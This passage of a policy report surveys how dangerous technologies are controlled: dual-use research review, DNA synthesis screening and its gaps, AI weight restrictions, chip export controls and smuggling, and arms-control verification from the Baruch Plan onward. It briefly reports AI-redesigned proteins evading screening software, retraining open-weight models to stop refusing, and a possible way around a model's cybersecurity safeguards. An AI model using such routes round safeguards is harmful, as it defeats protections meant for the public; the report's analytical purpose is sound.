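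The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year and kept none of their methods secret, but it had more effect on later research. The year-long pause gave governments time to write conditions for such work, and in March 2012 the United States issued its first policy for reviewing dual-use research before it reaches the manuscript stage. Review at that stage is too late for most purposes, because the virus already exists and colleagues have usually heard about it.

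### Review before the experiment

The 2012 American policy required closer review of any project that involved both a dangerous agent or toxin from a list of 15 and an effect from a list of seven, such as making an agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. Reviewers judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to do serious harm. If so, the scientists had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which might involve safer methods, tighter security, regular checks or considering in advance how to publish.

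The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research dropped the list of agents, which creates more work for reviewers. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions must now assess all their life-science projects, not only those that already look risky. If 2 of a university's 2,000 projects are dangerous and reviewers wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, the committee will receive about 20 harmless projects along with the 2 dangerous ones.

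American review still depends on federal money. Denmark and Israel instead passed laws in 2008 that apply to both companies and universities. Danish law requires anyone who holds listed pathogens or certain related equipment to get a licence from a government biosecurity centre. Such laws are rare. The Global Health Security Index of 2021 found no national oversight of dual-use research in more than 90% of the 195 countries it assessed.

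### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. Checks on these orders can cover buyers whom no university committee will ever review. They became a policy concern after incidents such as the 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

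In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a DNA supplier screens orders. The company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards and finds they agree that suppliers should also verify every customer's identity, whatever the order contains.

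These checks are voluntary for most suppliers. They cost money and delay orders, so a company that skips them can undercut one that doesn't. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers had publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, and the 69 include many of the largest suppliers.

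On 5 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy them from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must normally block any job that approved software has not cleared. The penalties are similar to those under the gain-of-function policy. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

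The policy does not cover private buyers, although the executive order behind it was meant to include them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American human-pathogen research receives no federal money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further doubts from scientists who broadly welcome the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only to new benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

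Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two senators introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Secretary to regulate the industry. The House has its own bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. Suppliers support legislation because it would bind their cheaper competitors. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also support it and signed an open letter in June, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress to act*. California's governor approved a state law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The May version would have barred sales of benchtop machines in the state unless the maker followed the 2024 federal framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment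 manufacturers and providers* (2026). The federal government has since replaced that framework.

Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt a law in 2027 requiring screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and in August ministers were considering a legal requirement. Australia does not make screening a condition of importing DNA.

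China and India have no national screening policy, as Mehta and Hopkins note, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry's voluntary consortium. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases, so foreign suppliers that want to sell to them have a reason to comply with American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think those rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That would require a rule for the whole American market, but the present policy covers only the federally funded part.

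Tests suggest that even suppliers who screen orders often miss dangerous ones. In one test described by Zakaria and colleagues, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. This is partly because each supplier sees only its own orders. Software that checks several orders together is at an early stage. Researchers have also used AI to redesign proteins so that screening software no longer detected them. Major suppliers updated their software in response, but later tests found that performance still varied between products.

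Suppliers can check a customer without recognising the sequence, and a thorough check should have exposed an organisation with no laboratory. Reporting refused orders also helps. Suppose a buyer tries ten suppliers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If half of the refusals lead investigators to the buyer before the next attempt, that chance falls to about 18 per cent at the same refusal rate.

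### Restricting AI models and biological data

AI developers face Joliot's choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text-generating model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By August two graduate students had trained a similar model and published it. OpenAI released the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence that the smaller versions had been misused. Copying a leading model today takes far more compute, so withholding its weights delays others for longer. But the benefit ends as soon as another developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. ChinaTalk argues that China's AI industry is harder to govern through safeguards in the models because more of its models are open.

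A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still sell access over the internet, refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account. Once the weights are public, users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data instead. The American non-profit Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants when it trained Evo, a model that generates DNA sequences. Zakaria and colleagues report that scientists have still used the Evo family to design working viruses that infect only bacteria, which might one day treat infections. Excluding genomes gives limited protection, because they are in public databases and anyone with the model's weights can train it further on them. Restricting data is more promising for unpublished measurements, such as those linking a pathogen's genes to how well it spreads.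 EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), a campaign group's press release, cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had safeguards.

Developers can also reserve fuller capabilities for people they have checked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it restricted the model's answers on some biological topics and announced a less restricted version for vetted institutions working on biodefence and the life sciences. Zakaria and colleagues describe a similar proposal, "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from banks' rules against money laundering and checks the user rather than the content of each request. Checking users preserves more defensive research than a general refusal, but it favours scientists at established institutions over capable scientists at small or poor ones. It also offers little protection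 against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed most such checks.

### Rediscovery and the cost to defenders

Withholding a result delays others only until somebody rediscovers it. Suppose each outside group has an independent 20 per cent chance a year of making the withheld discovery. The secret then has a 64 per cent chance of lasting two years if one group is working on the problem, and an 11 per cent chance if five are. Discoveries are often less independent, because one published finding prompts everyone to ask the same next question. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were running the difficult experiment on fission neutrons, and both had the answer within about two months of learning of fission. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper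 on making a new bomb material from uranium-238. That July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed much the same idea without having seen Turner's paper.

Withholding research from publication can itself reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

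Secrecy also keeps useful knowledge from allies and defenders. When France fell, members of Joliot's team took their preference for heavy water to England, and the British came to share their view that carbon was an unlikely moderator. A measurement that might have corrected them was in one of the papers the Americans had withheld. Similarly, if withholding a result about a virus delays an attacker by two years and a vaccine by three, the world is unprotected for an extra year.

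Szilard and the biosecurity board both proposed to avoid this drawback by sharing the details privately. That works best with few recipients, because the chance of a leak grows with the number of laboratories that know the details. But a short list of recipients leaves out most of the people who might have developed a defence.

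## Controls on exports of materials, equipment and chips

An export control requires a licence for listed goods, software or knowledge to leave a country. It lets a government refuse a foreign buyer without a treaty or the buyer's consent. Controls on equipment can limit a laboratory even if it rediscovers a withheld result, because it still has to buy or build the machines it needs, and sometimes only a handful of firms know how to make them.

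A buyer who is refused an export can try another seller, pay a smuggler or start production at home. The refusal causes a shortage only until these sources together meet the buyer's needs. Suppose a weapons programme needs 1,000 of some part each year. Smugglers bring in 200 a year, and a home factory makes 50 in its first year and doubles its output every year. The shortage then lasts four years. If a foreign seller outside the controls also supplies 700 a year, it lasts only one. Exporting countries therefore have a strong reason to act together.

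### How a licence application works

A frequency converter turns mains electricity into the high-frequency alternating current that drives high-speed motors. Textile mills use these converters, and so do plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. A German manufacturer might receive an order for 200 of them from a trading company in Dubai, which says they are for a spinning mill in a third country.

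The manufacturer first compares the product with the control list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers frequency converters that run at 600 hertz or more, hold the frequency to within 0.2 per cent and have a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes. A converter needs a licence only if it meets all these conditions, so many ordinary models do not need one. If the product needs a licence, the manufacturer applies to the national licensing office, names the buyer, the final user and the purpose, and attaches the final user's signed promise not to divert or resell the goods.

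A buyer who was building a bomb would also sign that promise, so officials have to check it. They look for the companies' names on lists of past offenders, ask intelligence agencies about the mill and consider whether a mill of that size needs 200 converters. They may also send embassy staff to visit the mill before or after delivery.

The trading company could avoid the list by ordering a model that stops at 590 hertz. Most supplier countries therefore have a catch-all rule for unlisted products. An exporter needs a licence for such a product only if it knows the product is meant for a nuclear weapons programme, or if the government has told it of suspicions that this is the case.

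If Germany refuses the licence, it notifies the other members of the group. If the same buyer then approaches an Italian firm, Italy is expected to consult Germany before approving an essentially identical sale. This consultation also reassures Germany that its refusal will not hand the order to a competitor. But a buyer can try again under a new company name, and manufacturers in countries outside the group never hear of the refusal.

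### The four supplier groups

Each of the main export control groups began after a failure or a change in the threat. India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and seven exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group added its dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret bomb programme. Iraq had also made chemical weapons from commercial chemicals and used them against Iran, which led other countries to form the Australia Group. Seven industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, which ran the Western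 embargo on the Soviet bloc, after the Cold War.

Any CoCom member could veto another member's sale, but Wassenaar members have no veto. A Wassenaar member may approve a sale that another has refused, and only has to tell the rest afterwards, normally within 60 days.

All four groups change their lists, rules and membership by consensus, so a single objection can block a change. China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. Members can also agree to loosen the rules. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

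Russia belongs to three of the groups but not to the Australia Group, and it was chairing the missile regime when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Since then, Western members have been reluctant to share intelligence about smuggling in front of Russian officials, and Wassenaar has agreed on few substantial additions to its lists. Russia cannot remove existing entries, so new technologies are the most affected. Western governments have responded by adopting matching national controls. In September 2024 the United States restricted quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, and it dropped the licence requirement for many sales to countries that had done the same. The European Union added similar items in 2025. These countries can act faster without Russia, but they have no agreed procedure for bringing in a supplier that is not already an ally.

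### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a buyer could get around the licensing system. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took home centrifuge designs and an equally useful list of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan then bought components separately from European suppliers. Many of these suppliers broke no law, because the control lists covered complete centrifuges better than their parts. In 1978 a British firm sold Pakistan frequency converters. Britain tightened its rules after a member of parliament asked about the order, but the first shipment had already left.

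From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology on to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and other equipment for an enrichment plant, and also received a bomb design. For the Libyan order, a Malaysian factory machined components, which it said it had thought were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey assembled electrical equipment, and a South African company built pipework. Much of this passed through Dubai, where middlemen supplied false paperwork. Many of these firms worked in countries that were outside the supplier groups or had weak export laws. Few people outside the centre of the network could have seen that the orders were for an enrichment plant.

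American and British intelligence agencies watched the network for several years, with help from inside it. They learned more about its customers by waiting, but the sales continued. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya, and searchers found containers of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December and handed over documents that exposed much of the rest of the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and no foreign investigator questioned him directly.

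The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 that April, which required countries outside the groups to control their exports too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a catch-all rule in May, Pakistan passed an export-control law in September, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. These changes made it harder to repeat Khan's methods, but they could not undo his earlier sales, which included digital designs that investigators later found on computers in Switzerland. States that had learned to build their own centrifuges no longer depended on a seller.

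### Encryption and AI models

In the 1990s the United States applied export controls to information in the form of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and usually let companies export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 computers to try enough of them in eight days to read a message from the export version of the Netscape browser. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so finding a 128-bit key this way was far from feasible.

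People abroad could get strong encryption software without buying it from American companies. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not restrict printed books, so his supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 such products from 35 countries. American firms complained that they were losing sales to protect technology that was not secret, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

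The export limits on encryption worked for a time. Many firms shipped one weakly encrypted version of their products worldwide instead of maintaining two, which suited intelligence agencies but left ordinary users exposed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the old export-grade keys.

Unlike Zimmermann, an AI developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can cut off foreign users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign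 staff, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality.

According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, a problem the company called narrow. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The brief suspension showed that an export control can stop access to a hosted model within hours, though it cut off allies and Americans too. Such a control would not have worked on a model whose weights were already public.

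In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a more general control on weights, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the largest models and set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

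### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

Chips are easier to restrict than AI model weights because few companies can make them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. American export controls apply to chips made in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American software or equipment.

Chipmaking equipment is even more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but, under American pressure, let the licence lapse before ASML had shipped it. Most of the other essential tools come from three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments can therefore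 jointly deny China a complete modern production line, and the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older ASML machines and exposes some layers several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. The concentration of equipment suppliers is also why some proposals for an international AI agreement would use chips to verify compliance.

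On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (see its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip to China as the A800.

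The bureau closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid the controls by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had fast memory and was good at running trained models. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Three companies make nearly all of it. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argued that significant gaps in the memory controls were still helping China catch up.

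The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In September it extended its blacklist to firms owned by companies already on it, but in November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the H200, a chip with a score of about 15,800.

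The seller's shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales of that chip, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and the seller had to list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places. Some of these conditions did more to protect supplies for American customers than to prevent misuse. The H200 scores more than three times the threshold that the United States considered dangerous in 2022, although better chips had appeared by the time these conditions were set.

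Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in one quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

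### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also obtained chips without American permission. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022), roughly a third of China's total. The estimate's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server-maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed much of it on to China. Epoch then guesses how much smuggling goes undetected. Before any allowance for false allegations, the total would be about 350,000 if the known cases are 80 per cent of it, and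 2.8 million if they are 10 per cent. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are close, but both may draw on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. All these figures are uncertain, but even the low ones show that smuggling is not a minor problem. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so enforcement has to stop them before they cross the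 border.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until late 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from rented and domestic chips.

A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million points of total performance. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on that many chips. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use but rules out the largest training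 runs. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between two buildings.

The rule covers chips already in a data centre if their use changes. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule is too new to know how well it works, but a Chinese customer who hides behind a foreign company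 would still be hard to find.

### Buying time and speeding up self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls point to how little AI computing power China can produce for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI capacity as the United States this year. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, concludes that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

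Critics answer that the controls gave China a reason to build an industry it might otherwise have neglected. Nvidia held about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's chairman Eric Xu now says its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* links this to the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, after which Chinese officials pushed companies towards domestic chips. Xu conceded that the imported chips are faster, but argued that buyers can count on Huawei's supply. Huawei's founder has spoken of leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* advises taking such predictions seriously. The developer DeepSeek plans to install at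 least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

Both sides can be right about the present. A domestic firm's share of the market rises when its foreign competitor leaves, even if the country ends up with fewer chips, and Xu admits that Huawei cannot meet demand at home. The two sides disagree about later years. Suppose China would buy a fifth of Nvidia's output if it could. To replace that, Huawei would have to raise its output from the present 4 per cent of Nvidia's to about 20 per cent. Epoch expects the shortage of memory to ease by 2030, but other bottlenecks would remain.

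It is harder to tell how much of China's effort the controls caused. Beijing set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the main American rule. Its refusal to admit H200s in 2026 is also evidence against the view that selling chips would keep China dependent. Critics of the controls could reply that Beijing refuses the chips because it has learned that Washington may cut off the supply at any time. This is plausible, but if so, relaxing the controls now would not undo the effect. The controls have probably kept China's computing power well below what it would otherwise have been for several years, and strengthened a Chinese chip industry that will make them less effective later.

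China can also withhold goods that the United States needs. It dominates the supply of rare earths and of minor metals such as gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. After the November rule, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that a suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. North Korea or Libya could not retaliate like this. A government that restricts exports to an economy as large as China's has to consider what it might lose in return.

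## Treaties that ban weapons, and how compliance is checked

Unlike an export control, a treaty needs the consent of the states it restrains, so each state must gain something from it and have a way to find out whether the others are cheating. Verification is any method the parties use to check each other's compliance, from inspections inside factories to satellite observation alone.

The three main weapons treaties and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for controlling atomic energy, differ in what they asked of states and in how anyone would notice a breach.

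| Design | What states gave up | What they received | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Control of uranium, thorium and dangerous nuclear plants; later, the American bombs | Nuclear power under international management, and an eventual end to the American monopoly | An international authority would run every dangerous plant, so any other such plant would be a violation |
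| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all members but five | Peaceful nuclear technology, some assurance about neighbours, and a promise of disarmament talks | Inspectors account for nuclear material |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons, for all members | The same promise from the others | Members rely on their own intelligence services |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons, for all members | The same promise from the others, and easier trade in some chemicals | Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand |

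### What inspectors might see

Rivals often build weapons that cancel each other out, and both would be richer if they agreed to stop, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors would learn too much. A team that searches an air base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

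They derive two conditions for an agreement. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future years, this requires:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the agreement, which a cheater would lose, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment. It includes λ because success also reveals the cheating, though by then the cheater has the weapon.

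If λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1, monitoring has to catch at least 39 per cent of attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable (*G* is 200), the minimum rises to 94 per cent.

The second condition is that the inspecting side must not learn so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the agreement. If any monitoring that catches more than 60 per cent of attempts would expose the inspected state to attack, the first agreement in the example is possible and the second is not. If inspection carried no such danger, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected state could allow inspectors to see everything without harming itself.

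Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval treaties of the same period did not need inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could count the hulls. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and to inspect each other. American negotiators at first demanded access to any missile site at any time, but their own government realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for narrower access and a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

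A neutral inspectorate can also ease the problem by reporting only whether a state has complied, if both sides trust it and no spies join it. Coe and Vaynman's cases cover arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They show that the trade-off was present in the most expensive rivalries, but not that it alone prevented agreement in each. A change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible between adversaries, according to *Jane Vaynman, “Enemies in Agreement”*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987 under new leadership.

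Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify 24 weapons technologies to find which make the trade-off worst. They compare how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and industries use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that closer look exposes many unrelated secrets.

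| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with varied monitoring | Warships, tanks, laser weapons: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

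Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone". Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried three times to limit weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. They also feared that close inspection would expose secrets about their military and commercial satellites.

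The two papers give different reasons why a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964 but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' move into underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets, still launched from open pads. Both changes happened within a few years, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

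### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would survey and control the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every dangerous plant, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would license national governments to do safer work, such as running research reactors.

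International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. A national enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and an inspector has to work out which. If only the international authority could run such plants, anyone else's would be a violation whatever its purpose, which Baruch called an "unambiguous danger signal". The authority would also spread its plants around the world, and Baruch warned that a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

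Violators would face swift penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working and the penalties were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, he proposed a convention banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, with measures to check compliance to follow once it took effect. He also refused to give up the veto. Only the United States had nuclear bombs at the time, and the Soviet ban would have required states to destroy their existing bombs, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram.

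In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the vote settled nothing. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

One explanation for the failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Soviet documents partly support this view. University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which introduces them, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 cable in which Molotov linked the atomic talks to a separate debate on reducing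 armaments in general.

The American terms are another proposed explanation. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs, whereas under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. The American terms also fit Coe and Vaynman's second condition, because American planners knew little about where Soviet industry was, and a survey of mines and factories would have helped them choose targets.

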